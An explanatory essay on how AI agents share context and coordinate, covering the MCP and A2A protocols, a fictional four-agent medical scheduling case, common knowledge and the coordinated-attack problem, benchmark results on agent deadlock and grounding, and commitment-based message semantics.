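# How AI agents can share context, negotiate and pursue shared goals

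## What AI agents exchange today and what a message leaves open

An AI agent is a program that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal. Most agents now run on a large language model, a neural network that reads text and produces more text. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a calendar. The program carries out the tool calls the model writes, adds the results to the text, and runs the model again. When several agents work on one task, they coordinate mostly by message passing, in which each agent affects the information the others have only by sending them discrete messages. Researchers have asked since the 1980s what a group of agents needs besides messages.

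### Context, and why developers split the work

A language model's context is everything available to it when it produces its next output: instructions, history, files and tool results. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, treat the context as the agent's short-term memory and contrast it with the knowledge-based systems of the 1980s, which had a "tell" operation that stored a fact permanently. A language model has no such operation, so a fact in its prompt is available only for the current session and doesn't benefit the next user. Messages between agents work the same way. In all the systems that *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) compares, a message is text added to the recipient's context, and it doesn't change the recipient's underlying model.

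Every context has a maximum length, and models get worse at using a context long before it is full. This is one reason to divide work. *Glite ARF* (2026), a framework for running research projects with coding agents, gives each stage of a project to a separate subagent, so the planning subagent's context doesn't include the fifty paper summaries that another subagent has read. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes the gain with a simple mathematical model. If a single agent works through W independent branches of L steps each in one growing context, its excess error grows in proportion to (WL)². With a fresh context for each branch, the total grows only in proportion to W. A single agent that clears its context between branches gets the same benefit, so the gain comes from managing context, not from adding a second agent.

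Speed is a better argument for having several agents, because independent pieces of work can run side by side. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites Agent Swarm, a system with up to three hundred subagents for the Kimi models of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The same survey of earlier work describes a case where running sixteen agents in parallel stopped helping once they all ran into the same bug. Agents may also need different tools, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, and different tools come with different permissions. An insurer's agent, for example, may read claims that a clinic's agent may not. The agents may also belong to different organisations. Separate permissions and owners would remain even if contexts had no limit, and they rule out sending every agent everything. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) finds that, across the field, the constraints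 that lead developers to use several agents are often the ones that make full sharing infeasible.

### What MCP and A2A carry

Two open standards cover most of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A server publishes a list of its tools with the inputs each one takes, and the agent's program calls them. A call from a medical agent might look like this:

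```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_appointments",
            "arguments": {"diagnosis": "R07.9", "near": "02139"}}}
```

The message names a function and fills in its arguments, here the code for unspecified chest pain and a postcode. A full call adds the protocol version and some details about the caller. MCP has no standard place for the reason for the request or for what other agents have found. A developer can add an argument for either, but only that developer's software will be able to use it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post of 28 July announced the end of sessions. Each request is now self-contained, and a server that needs to keep information between calls must issue a label that the model passes back.

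Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 for agents that delegate work to other agents. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) reduces it to four objects. An agent card describes who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state (working, completed, rejected, waiting for input and so on). A message holds text, files or structured data, and an artifact is what the task produced. The caller sees the other agent's card and the states of the task, but not that agent's memory, model or plan. This opacity is a stated principle of the A2A specification, and it is sensible between competing firms. The specification also defines a "context", but this is an optional identifier that groups related tasks and messages, not a shared memory.

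The two standards fit two ways of dealing with another agent. An agent that serves as a tool has a described input and output, and the caller keeps control, while a peer decides for itself how to do the work. In an example from *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026), a restaurant's agent makes an MCP call to check its own inventory and asks a supplier's agent for an ingredient. The supplier's agent can answer over several turns and offer a substitute if the ingredient is out of stock. The two cases differ in the interaction, since the same program can sit behind either interface. An appointment service called as a tool returns a list of free slots, but as a peer it could ask whether the patient is able to travel, or turn the task down.

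Agent protocols differ in how much they help agents establish what a message means. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) rated 18 of them and found that the protocols generally covered delivery and message format well, but clarification, shared context and verification thinly. MCP got no credit for those last three, while A2A got full credit for clarification and context and partial credit for verification.

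### Four agents and one patient

The news site VentureBeat illustrates this gap with a fictional case. A patient needs to see a specialist. A symptom agent assesses the complaint and passes a diagnosis code to a scheduling agent, which books the nearest available appointment. An insurance agent verifies the patient's cover, and a pharmacy agent checks that a drug is available. All four agents follow their instructions and complete their tasks, and every message they send arrives. Yet the drug conflicts with the patient's history, which the symptom agent had but did not pass on because it was not responsible for checking drug interactions. The insurance agent had also found better cover at another clinic, but the scheduling agent never received this information.

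The first thing the agents lack is shared information. The drug history and the insurance finding were each in one agent's context, and the agents that needed them had no way to know there was anything to ask for.

Suppose the developers fix this, and all four agents can read the whole file. The nearby clinic has a slot on Tuesday, and the clinic with better insurance cover has one in three weeks. The scheduling agent is instructed to favour the earlier date, and the insurance agent the lower bill. Both agents have all the facts, but they still disagree because their instructions set different priorities. They need a way to settle the conflict, such as a ranking set by the patient, a bargain, or someone who makes the final decision.

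Suppose they have such a rule and use it to settle on Tuesday. On Monday the clinic cancels. The scheduling agent finds a new date a month later, by which time the patient's prescription will have run out. The pharmacy agent finished its task last week and has no reason to look again, and nothing obliges the scheduling agent to warn it. No agent had the patient's care as its goal, only its own task. A shared goal in this sense involves duties to notice when the plan has failed, to tell the others, and to keep going until the patient is looked after or somebody with authority calls the effort off.

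Agents can also share a goal but lack shared context. Two agents at one hospital may have exactly the same goal and still prescribe the wrong drug because one of them never saw the patient's file.

### Where the demand comes from

Research on multi-agent systems dates from the 1980s and 1990s, and Bădică and colleagues list coordination, cooperation, automated negotiation and the emergence of norms among its basic subjects. Researchers built languages for agents to communicate in, notably KQML in the early 1990s and later FIPA-ACL. Each message carried an explicit type, so that software could tell a query from a statement of belief or a commitment. These languages depended on vocabularies that experts wrote by hand, and Yuan and colleagues judge such languages too rigid for open settings. Language models removed the need for the vocabularies, and most developers dropped the message types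 as well.

In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a position paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) criticise the new field for borrowing the name "multi-agent system" while ignoring the research behind it. They make four complaints. First, developers train language models alone, to answer users, and then script their social behaviour through prompts. Second, developers design environments on the assumption that every participant is a language model. Third, the agents mostly take turns under a central program, whereas real agents would act at unpredictable times, and they communicate in natural language, which is inefficient and ambiguous. Fourth, researchers report "emergent" group behaviour without measuring it. La Malfa and colleagues searched the literature from 2022 to 2025 and found 22 works that dealt explicitly with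 agents acting asynchronously. One running list of articles in the field has more than 1,400 entries.

Part of the criticism is already outdated. *Avalon-M1* cites 2026 systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek whose long-lived agents can receive individual messages, wait for a reply and use a common repository. The paper itself is about training agents on rewards for the group's result. The complaint about messages is less outdated. An A2A task records that one agent has given work to another, which is a limited version of the older idea of a commitment. MCP also has tasks for long-running work, but only in an extension outside its core.

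In January 2026, Outshift, a unit of the networking company Cisco, made a more commercial version of the demand. In *Scaling Out Superintelligence*, Pandey (2026) argues that today's infrastructure handles discovery, access control and message passing, but that agents still lack shared meaning. He proposes an "Internet of Cognition" with three parts. Cognition state protocols would let agents align on what they are trying to do and negotiate trade-offs, by exchanging readable statements or, between closely connected models, internal state. A cognition fabric would be a shared memory, with versions and access policies, that makes what one agent learns available to others. Cognition engines would help agents reason together, or hold them to limits on security, cost and legal compliance. Cisco has an interest in this sort of infrastructure. The paper reports no experiment, and according to VentureBeat,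 Outshift presented it as a call to action, with code and specifications still in progress. Pandey also overstated the problem when he told the site that agents today have "no grounding, negotiation or coordination or common intent", since an A2A agent can stop a task to ask for missing input. The proposal is still useful as a list of demands. Its first two parts match fairly closely what was missing in the patient's case, though it uses one set of protocols for two different problems, settling conflicts and sharing a goal.

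### Whether better messages would be enough

One objection to all of this is that the symptom agent could have sent the drug history. A2A messages can hold any text, and models read text well, so perhaps the developers wrote poor instructions and need to write better ones. La Malfa and colleagues include this view among the replies to their own: natural language is enough for communication and a simple central program for coordination.

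If votes, offers and shared files count as messages because they reach an agent as data, the objection cannot be wrong. To be testable, it has to make the narrower claim that agents would do well if the content, order and timing of their messages improved and everything else stayed the same. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) offers a way to test whether a team's failure comes from its communication. It compares the team with a full-information reader, the same model given all the private evidence in its own context. If the reader succeeds where the team fails, the loss comes from communication, and better messages could in principle recover it. If the reader also fails, the problem is in the reasoning.

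They also calculate how much information a bad message format must lose. In one case, one agent knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If each reports only its estimate of the probability that the two match, both report 50% whatever they have seen. The unavoidable loss is I(Y; U | S, P), where Y is the answer, U is all the private evidence, S is what both agents already share and P is the exact probabilities they report. This measures the information about the answer that the evidence still holds after the reports. Here it equals log 2, or one bit, which is all the information there was about the answer. In a version that also required checking capacity and temperature limits, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications gave 60.

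The rest of the study mostly supports the objection too. One agent held a table and another knew which entry mattered. When the first agent sent entries under a tight length limit without knowing the question, the two main models answered 74 of 100 cases. They answered all 100 when the second agent sent its question first, but for small tables a more compact encoding worked just as well without the question. A table of 1,024 entries was the exception. The larger model received the whole table but answered only 22 of 25 cases. It answered all 25 when the researchers gave it more room to reason.

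In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 failed debates among groups of open-weight models. In 94.9% of them, the group failed to correct an error, even though the correction had often already come up in the debate. In 83.4%, there was a fault in how the group reached agreement. Successful debates contained reasoning errors just as often, but the groups recovered from them. Giving agents a way to retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on two question-answering sets from 74.6% to 36.4%, while raising the number of agents from three to seven brought no significant improvement.

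*Silo-Bench* (2026) reports the same weakness in teams of up to 100 agents, which formatted messages and answered each other competently but combined the results badly. The most common failure, at 37.2%, was submitting an answer before hearing from enough of the other agents. This is ambiguous evidence, because a stricter rule about whom to ask might well fix it. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes only 2.6% of the problems practitioners report to message exchange. That doesn't help the objection much either, because the category covers malformed messages and dropped connections, so the low figure suggests only that delivery works, which nobody had disputed.

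All these experiments give the agents one question with one right answer, or nearly so, so they test the lack of shared information and hardly test the other two things that are missing. Even a reader with all the information cannot say whether the patient should take Tuesday's appointment or the cheaper one, because that depends on whose instructions count. A fair test of such cases would give every agent the whole file from the start, leave their instructions in conflict, and change the circumstances after they had agreed. The objection would stand if better messages alone led the agents to a settlement, and they kept to it or warned each other when it failed. It would not stand if this happened only after somebody added a rule for deciding, an arbiter or a binding commitment.

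## Common knowledge: what messages over an unreliable channel cannot provide

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Some joint actions require common knowledge. Agents provably cannot create it by exchanging messages over a channel that may lose them, however well they word the messages.

### Knowing the same fact and knowing it together

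The standard definitions come from Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. They wrote about networks of processors, but the definitions fit any agents that observe things and exchange messages. An agent i knows a fact φ, written Kᵢφ, if φ is true in every situation that i's observations so far leave open. A group can stand in several relations to the same fact:

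- Dφ, distributed knowledge: somebody who knew everything the members know between them would know φ.
- Sφ: at least one member knows φ.
- Eφ: every member knows φ, that is, K₁φ ∧ K₂φ ∧ … ∧ Kₙφ.
- Eᵏφ: the phrase "everyone knows that" stands k times before φ, so E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ.
- Cφ, common knowledge: Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …, with no last term.

Each state implies all those above it in the list. Among the four medical agents, the conflict between the drug and the patient's history was only distributed knowledge, because one agent had the history and another had the prescription.

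A puzzle about muddy children shows that Eφ is weaker than Cφ. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the other's mud but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks each whether they can prove that they are muddy. Both answer no, but when he asks again, both answer yes. Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have answered yes the first time, and Bob reasons the same way about her. Without the announcement, this reasoning fails, because for all Alice knows, Bob might have seen no mud and thought that nobody was muddy. The announcement works because each child sees the other hear it, so telling each child in private would not help.

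If a developer puts the same instruction in two agents' prompts, both agents know it, but like the children before the announcement, they lack common knowledge of it unless the text also states that both have received it. Common knowledge doesn't require an agent to work through an infinite list of statements about who knows what. Halpern and Moses also characterise it by the equation Cφ ≡ E(φ ∧ Cφ), which means that φ is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both φ and that φ is common knowledge. A single public event can bring this about.

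### The coordinated attack

Two generals are camped on opposite hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. Neither general will attack if no message gets through. General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn. A cannot rely on B to attack until B's confirmation arrives, B cannot rely on A without knowing that it arrived, and each further confirmation raises the same problem.

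Halpern and Moses prove that no exchange of messages can solve this. They assume the generals have rules which guarantee that, in every possible run of events, either both attack or neither does, and then use induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack.

1. If no message arrives, there is no attack.
2. Assume that no run with k delivered messages ends in an attack, and suppose that some run with k + 1 does.
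3. Now change that run so that the enemy captures the last messenger to get through, and everyone who sets out after him. The sender of that last message observes exactly the same events as before, and so still attacks.
4. The rules guarantee that the generals attack together, so the other general attacks too. But only k messages arrived in the changed run, which contradicts the assumption.

The generals therefore never attack, even on a night when every messenger gets through, because they lack common knowledge. Under the guarantee, a general who attacks knows that the other is attacking, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Any attack would thus be common knowledge, but each delivered message adds at most one level to that chain. Halpern and Moses also prove more generally that, over an unreliable channel, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done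 so with no messages at all. With a shared clock, for instance, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

### Two agents that must deploy together

Suppose agents A and B maintain two halves of a hospital's booking system and must switch to a new record format together. If only one deploys the change, neither half can read the other's records. Only A has run the tests, so it sends B a notice when the change is ready. Each agent confirms every message it receives, and each message has a 10% chance of being lost, independently of the others.

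The agents can agree in advance that one message is decisive. Its sender deploys after sending it, and its receiver deploys if it arrives. The outcomes for a change that is ready are:

| Decisive message | What its arrival adds | Both deploy | One deploys alone | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, A to B | B knows the change is ready | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| First confirmation, B to A | A knows that B knows | 81% | 9% | 10% |
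| Second confirmation, A to B | B knows that A knows that B knows | 72.9% | 8.1% | 19% |

Each further confirmation removes only a tenth of the remaining risk and blocks more good deployments. Sending the original notice three times works much better, because both agents then deploy in 99.9% of cases and one deploys alone in 0.1%. Sending more copies cannot reduce the risk to zero.

Whoever sent the last message also stays unsure whether it arrived. Suppose A has sent the notice and hears nothing. Either the network lost the notice, with probability 0.1, or it delivered the notice and lost the confirmation, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability that B never got the notice is therefore 0.1 / 0.19, or 52.6%. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) shows that for a loss rate ε this probability is 1/(2 − ε), which is above one half however small ε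 is. The probability is the same at every later stage, so the sender of the hundredth confirmation, hearing nothing back, is as unsure that it arrived as A was about the notice.

### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), Rubinstein showed that the generals' problem can persist even when the players don't demand a perfect guarantee and only want to do well on average. Two players must coordinate, but only one of them learns which of two games they are in. Their computers automatically exchange confirmations until one goes missing. However many levels of "I know that you know" have built up by then, the situation still differs sharply from common knowledge.

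Morris and Shin work through a version that fits the deployment. Suppose the change has a 20% chance of being faulty, in which case A sends nothing. An agent earns 1 if both deploy a working change, loses 3 if it deploys alone or deploys a faulty change, and gets 0 if it holds.

If B receives no notice, it holds. Either the change is faulty (0.2) or the network lost the notice (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), so the change is faulty with probability 71%, and deploying would lose B 1.86 on average even if A always deployed a working change. A also holds if it has sent a notice and heard nothing. With probability 52.6%, B never received the notice and is holding, so deploying earns A at most 0.474 − 3 × 0.526 = −1.11. If B confirms the notice and hears nothing back, it faces the same odds that A has not received the confirmation and is holding, so B holds too. The same reasoning applies after each further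 confirmation, so neither agent ever deploys, even after a hundred confirmations.

Agents that follow orders avoid this. If A deploys whenever the change is ready and B deploys on receiving the notice, A earns 0.48 on average and B 0.72. Morris and Shin conclude that coordination is much easier for programs that follow fixed rules than for agents with interests of their own. The difference comes from the payoffs, because an A that holds loses nothing when B deploys alone. If A shared B's loss, then after hearing nothing it would expect to lose 1.42 by holding and 1.11 by deploying, so it would follow the rule and deploy. The argument also requires each agent to reason through every level and to expect the same of the other. It does not depend much on the details of the exchange. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that it holds with more realistic timing and with more than two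 players.

### Ways out and what they cost

A public event that all the agents observe at once creates common knowledge. Software has trouble reproducing this because even a reliable network delivers messages at slightly uncertain times. Halpern and Moses consider a message from A to B that always arrives, either immediately or after ε seconds, but doesn't state when it was sent. Each further level of "A knows that B knows" then takes another ε seconds, so the agents never reach common knowledge. If they share a clock and the message states when A sent it, the guaranteed delivery time gives them common knowledge after ε seconds. A mediator who informs both sides is a less demanding substitute. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that the players can then coordinate on mutual knowledge alone, provided that few messages go missing.

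Shared state has a similar effect. Halpern and Moses show that when processors work from one common memory and their knowledge depends only on its contents, all the levels of knowledge from Dφ to Cφ are equivalent. For this to hold, agents must see changes in the same order and act on the memory's current contents. A language-model agent usually reads a file into its context and then works from that copy, which another agent's edit can make out of date. Distributed databases have a similar problem because different sites record the same transaction at slightly different times and can briefly show inconsistent histories. Preventing these inconsistencies means making agents wait for the store before they act.

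Agents can also accept high-probability beliefs in place of common knowledge. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaced knowledge with belief of at least probability p. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) defines an event as common p-belief if each agent gives it a probability of at least p, each gives a probability of at least p to all of them doing so, and the same holds at every further level. Morris and Shin report that where common knowledge would make coordination possible, common p-belief with p close enough to 1 makes it approximately possible, and that self-interested players need such common p-belief to coordinate.

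In the deployment, this favours sending fewer messages. Without confirmations, A believes with probability 0.9 that its notice arrived, and B is certain once it has the notice, so the notice's arrival makes it common 0.9-belief that the change is ready. Deploying then earns a self-interested A 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average if B deploys on receipt, which is also in B's interest. With endless confirmations, readiness never becomes common p-belief for any p above 47.4%, the probability that an unanswered message arrived. In *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, Morris (1999) makes the general point that more information can lower the degree of common belief. He also constructs cases in which each of two people almost always strongly believes that the other strongly believes, and so on without end, yet common p-belief above one half never arises.

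Conventions supply the common knowledge before anybody sends a message. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described a convention as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it and prefer to do the same, where all of this is common knowledge among them. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1960 that people can sometimes coordinate without a convention. He asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Options that stand out in this way are called focal points.

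A, B and their developer could adopt a rule to deploy every Sunday at noon. They would need no messages, but A could not reliably call off a faulty change. Morris and Shin find the same rigidity in a game where players choose from a continuous range of actions and want to match each other. Even when the players have common p-belief about which action would be best for everyone, with p very close to 1, the only equilibrium is to take the same action every time, regardless of which would be best.

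### Real systems work without it

Distributed databases routinely commit transactions over networks that lose and delay messages, which suggests that the impossibility has little practical importance. Halpern and Moses raise this objection and largely accept it. Common knowledge corresponds to perfectly simultaneous action, and most tasks need less. If every agent receives a broadcast within ε seconds of the others, they get ε-common knowledge, which is enough for them to act within ε seconds of each other. If messages always arrive but may take any length of time, agents can still guarantee that everyone acts eventually. They can also agree to act at a given reading of their own clocks, or at the end of a numbered phase. They can safely behave as if they had common knowledge when nothing they will ever observe could contradict it.

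These weaker guarantees still depend on the network. If it may lose every message from some point on, no rules can guarantee even that both generals eventually attack if one does. Real systems resend messages, which works as long as the connection recovers. This is enough for most of what agents do, such as booking an appointment, because they can repeat or undo a step. The impossibility matters when a brief mismatch does lasting harm, as it might when two agents each transfer half of a payment that cannot be reversed. It is a weak argument for new agent infrastructure in general, since a shared database and a resend rule cover most cases.

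### Tests with language-model agents

Language-model agents also fail to coordinate when no messages are lost. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests them on the dining philosophers, a classic problem from concurrent computing. Five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. At each of up to 30 steps, an agent can take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait. If all five take their left fork at once, every fork is in use and nobody can eat, which is a deadlock. *DPBench* also counts a run as a deadlock if it reaches the last step before everyone has eaten enough.

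When the agents acted simultaneously and could not communicate, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 76.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in 13.3%. Five copies of one model tend to reason alike and reach for the same side, which would help them find Schelling's meeting place but makes deadlock more likely here. When the agents took turns, GPT-5.2, Llama and Gemini never deadlocked. Claude still deadlocked in 60% of runs because it waited too often and ran out of steps.

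Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the set-up for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Change to the simultaneous game | Deadlocked runs |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% |
| Three rounds | 0% |
| Five rounds | 5% |
| Prompt to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| Prompt to vary the timing of grabs | 0% |
| Prompt rule: even seats take the right fork first, odd seats the left | 0% |
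| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

The most informative result is that a single round of messages hardly helped, even though every message went to every agent, which made the channel about as public as software can make it. The agents could learn that their plans clashed, but had no further round in which to decide who should give way. Three rounds gave them time to do so, but took four to five times as many model calls. The seating rule, a convention in Lewis's sense that was written into the prompt, worked without any messages, and the group ate more meals per step with it (0.733) than with three rounds of talk (0.557).

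Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, decides whether agents coordinate. Their results support the claim about the protocol but not the one about capability. Under the same protocol, the models ranged from 25% to 90%. Reminding Gemini to think about the other agents nearly eliminated its coordination failures, and a stronger model might think about them without a reminder. They varied the messages and prompts only for Gemini, with 20 to 30 runs per condition. Larger groups also helped the random agents, so the effect of group size comes mostly from the game itself.

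In *AGENTSNET*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested larger networks in which each agent could message only its neighbours, in synchronous rounds. The agents had to agree on a value, elect one leader, form pairs, choose groups so that no neighbours shared one, or pick a minimal set of coordinators that covered every link. On networks of 4 to 16 agents, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 80% of instances. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents always agreed on a value and elected a leader in 96% of cases, but they succeeded in only 58% of the grouping tasks and 40% of the coordinator tasks. One shared rule can settle a value or a leader, but in the harder tasks each agent's right choice depends on what its neighbours choose.

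With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell almost to zero at 100 agents. Strict scoring may explain much of this, because a run counted as a success only if every agent's answer fitted. If each agent independently got its part right 95% of the time, a group of 16 would succeed in 44% of runs and a group of 100 in 0.6%. All these models are also well behind today's. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports that Agashe and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in the cooperative games Overcooked and Hanabi. Language-model agents did well where common knowledge was clear, and worse the more they had to reason about each other's beliefs.

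The transcripts that Grötschla and colleagues read are more informative than the scores. Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, agents chose a strategy in their private reasoning and followed it without telling their neighbours. Agents also tended to accept what their neighbours told them, including mistakes about the shape of the network. A developer could put one strategy in every prompt, as with the seating rule, but only for tasks they have foreseen.

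## Agreeing on what a request means

Two agents can read the same request differently even when no message is lost. Suppose a British clinic's agent offers an American patient's agent an appointment on 06/04/2027. The clinic means 6 April, but the patient's agent reads 4 June. They could discover the mismatch through grounding, the steps parties take to check that they understand a request in the same way.

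A message can fail in three ways. It may not arrive, which the sender can detect when no automatic confirmation comes back. It may arrive in a format the receiver's program can't parse. Software can detect this by checking the message against a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields a message must have and the values each field may take. Or the message may arrive and parse but mean different things to the two sides. The clinic's date fails in this third way, which neither a confirmation nor a schema check can detect.

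### Common ground

Common ground is what two people know, believe or assume together and know that they share. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan gave the standard account of how people build it, called grounding, in 1991, and *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) summarises their account. People build common ground piece by piece as they talk, and need to understand each other only well enough for their present purpose. Ordinary conversation therefore doesn't require endless levels of common knowledge (I know that you know that I know, and so on).

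The philosopher Robert Stalnaker modelled common ground as the propositions that the parties jointly take for granted. The possible situations consistent with these propositions form a set c. When one party asserts φ and the other accepts it, they discard the situations in which φ is false, leaving c ∩ φ. In the clinic's case, when the two agents seemed to agree, one kept the situations with an appointment in April and the other kept those with an appointment in June.

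People prevent this with small, mostly automatic moves. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) labels these moves in the messages of people and AI partners who arrange puzzle pieces together. If one partner mentions a red piece and there are several, the other asks which one (clarification). The first adds that it is the one with the stripes (repair). The second places it and asks for the next (acceptance). Acceptance alone is weak evidence of understanding. In studies where two people had maps showing different numbers of the same landmark, they could appear to agree while referring to different places. An agent that repeats the date to the clinic ("Friday 4 June, then") instead of replying "OK" therefore exposes the mistake.

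Language-model agents are unreliable at these moves. *PARLEY* (2026), a set of cooperative puzzles in which each agent has different information, attributes 17.4% of failures to poor grounding, mostly in tasks where the agents had to describe pictures to each other. One agent submitted "pink flip-flop" as a missing item, learned it was wrong and submitted it again, while its partner kept describing the remaining differences vaguely.

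Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, distinguish static grounding, which links words to something fixed such as an image, from dynamic grounding, in which the parties work out meanings over several turns. They ran 720 games in which two agents drew on a shared pool of resources for private projects. Every model could find the best joint plan when it worked alone with all the information. Among other failures, paired agents lost track of what they had settled in earlier turns and which project or plan a phrase referred to.

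To test whether agents build up common ground with a regular partner, Yao and colleagues also wiped one agent's context after each round. This lowered the share of rounds in which pairs reached the best joint plan by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better with a shared history than without one. The effects are modest and newer models have since overtaken these three, but the results suggest that a shared history helps agents less than human conversation might lead one to expect.

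### Messages defined by the sender's beliefs

The designers of KQML and FIPA-ACL tried to build meaning into the message types themselves. A KQML message opens with its type, called a performative:

```lisp
(tell :sender clinic :receiver scheduler
      :content "free(tuesday, 10:00)")
```

Telling meant reporting an entry in one's own knowledge base, and asking meant requesting an entry from another agent's. The scheme assumed that each agent had a knowledge base. According to Singh (2018) in *Service-Oriented Computing*, it also assumed that agents were cooperative, sincere and credulous.

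FIPA-ACL stated its assumptions in logic. Agent i may inform agent j of φ only under this condition:

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

B stands for belief. The first part requires i to believe φ. The second requires that i does not believe j already has an opinion about φ, whether firm (Bif) or tentative (Uif). The expected effect is that j comes to believe φ. A request is defined similarly, by what the sender wants and what it believes the receiver can do.

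The definition is exact but excludes some ordinary and useful messages. When the scheduling agent closes a booking by repeating "Tuesday at ten, then", it believes the clinic already knows this, so the message breaks the rule for informing. Yet reading an agreement back is one of the best ways to catch a misunderstanding. A seller who bluffs also breaks the rule, so the language is awkward for negotiation.

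Munindar Singh raised a more basic objection in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1999). He argued that definitions based on beliefs and intentions do not suit agents that different people build and run, because nobody can determine what such an agent believes, and so nobody can test whether it is using the language correctly. If the clinic's agent announces a free slot that does not exist, an outsider cannot tell whether it lied, made an error or never had anything that could be called a belief. The standard therefore offers no way to find out which side is at fault when an exchange fails.

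The objection applies at least as well to language models. They have no list of beliefs that a developer could print, as a program from the 1990s might have had, and a developer can't inspect another company's model anyway.

### Messages defined by what the sender owes

Singh instead defines messages by their public consequences. An auction bidder who raises a hand owes the price if the bid wins, whatever the bidder was thinking. A message between agents can work the same way if each type of message has a fixed effect on who owes what to whom. The basic unit is a commitment, an obligation of one agent to another to bring something about, which outsiders can check. Researchers commonly write it as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), meaning that the debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true.

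Suppose the clinic's agent offers to hold Tuesday's ten o'clock appointment if the scheduling agent confirms by noon on Monday. The offer creates C(clinic, scheduler, confirmation by Monday noon, appointment on Tuesday at ten), and later events change its state:

| Event | State of the clinic's commitment |
|---|---|
| The clinic sends the offer | Created, but conditional |
| Monday noon passes without a confirmation | Expired; the clinic owes nothing |
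| The scheduler confirms on Sunday | In force without further conditions |
| The doctor sees the patient on Tuesday at ten | Fulfilled |
| The scheduler says the patient no longer needs the slot | Released by the creditor |
| The clinic withdraws before Tuesday | Cancelled, if the rules allow it |
| Ten o'clock passes and no doctor is available | Violated |

Anyone with the message log and the clinic's records can work out which row applies. The rules for cancelling can impose new duties. For example, a clinic that withdraws after a confirmation may have to offer another date. Agents can still change their plans, and the rules make clear what they must do if they change them.

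In *Peach* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2026), developers describe an interaction by the acts each party may perform and by who has authority over each piece of information. In the paper's purchase example, the buyer requests a quote for an item, the seller names a price, and the buyer accepts or rejects it. Both may propose a price, but the seller's authority ranks higher. If the buyer sends an acceptance at its own price while the seller is sending a quote, the quote stands and the acceptance fails. The buyer can then accept at the quoted price. Once the parties have set an item or a price for a transaction, every later message about that transaction must use the same value.

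This approach does not settle what the words in a message refer to. A commitment to see the patient on 06/04/2027 is public, and the log records it exactly, but the two sides still disagree about when the clinic would violate it, because one reads the date as 6 April and the other as 4 June. An auction avoids the problem because the bidder and the auctioneer are both looking at the same lot. Agents that cannot point at things need agreed definitions, and the older languages offered little help with these. FIPA-ACL messages had a field for naming the vocabulary they used, but *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) notes that this field was only a label. Two agents with different vocabularies had no procedure for reconciling them.

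### What current protocols leave to the agents

Yuan and colleagues organise their survey of 18 protocols by the same three questions, with a communication layer for delivery, a syntactic layer for format and a semantic layer for meaning. The semantic layer has three functions. First, a request should specify its intended outcome in a way software can check, including what the agent may change and what counts as success. Second, the two sides should reconcile their vocabularies, including units and time zones, and ask for clarification when a term could translate in more than one way. Third, somebody should verify the result against the intended outcome.

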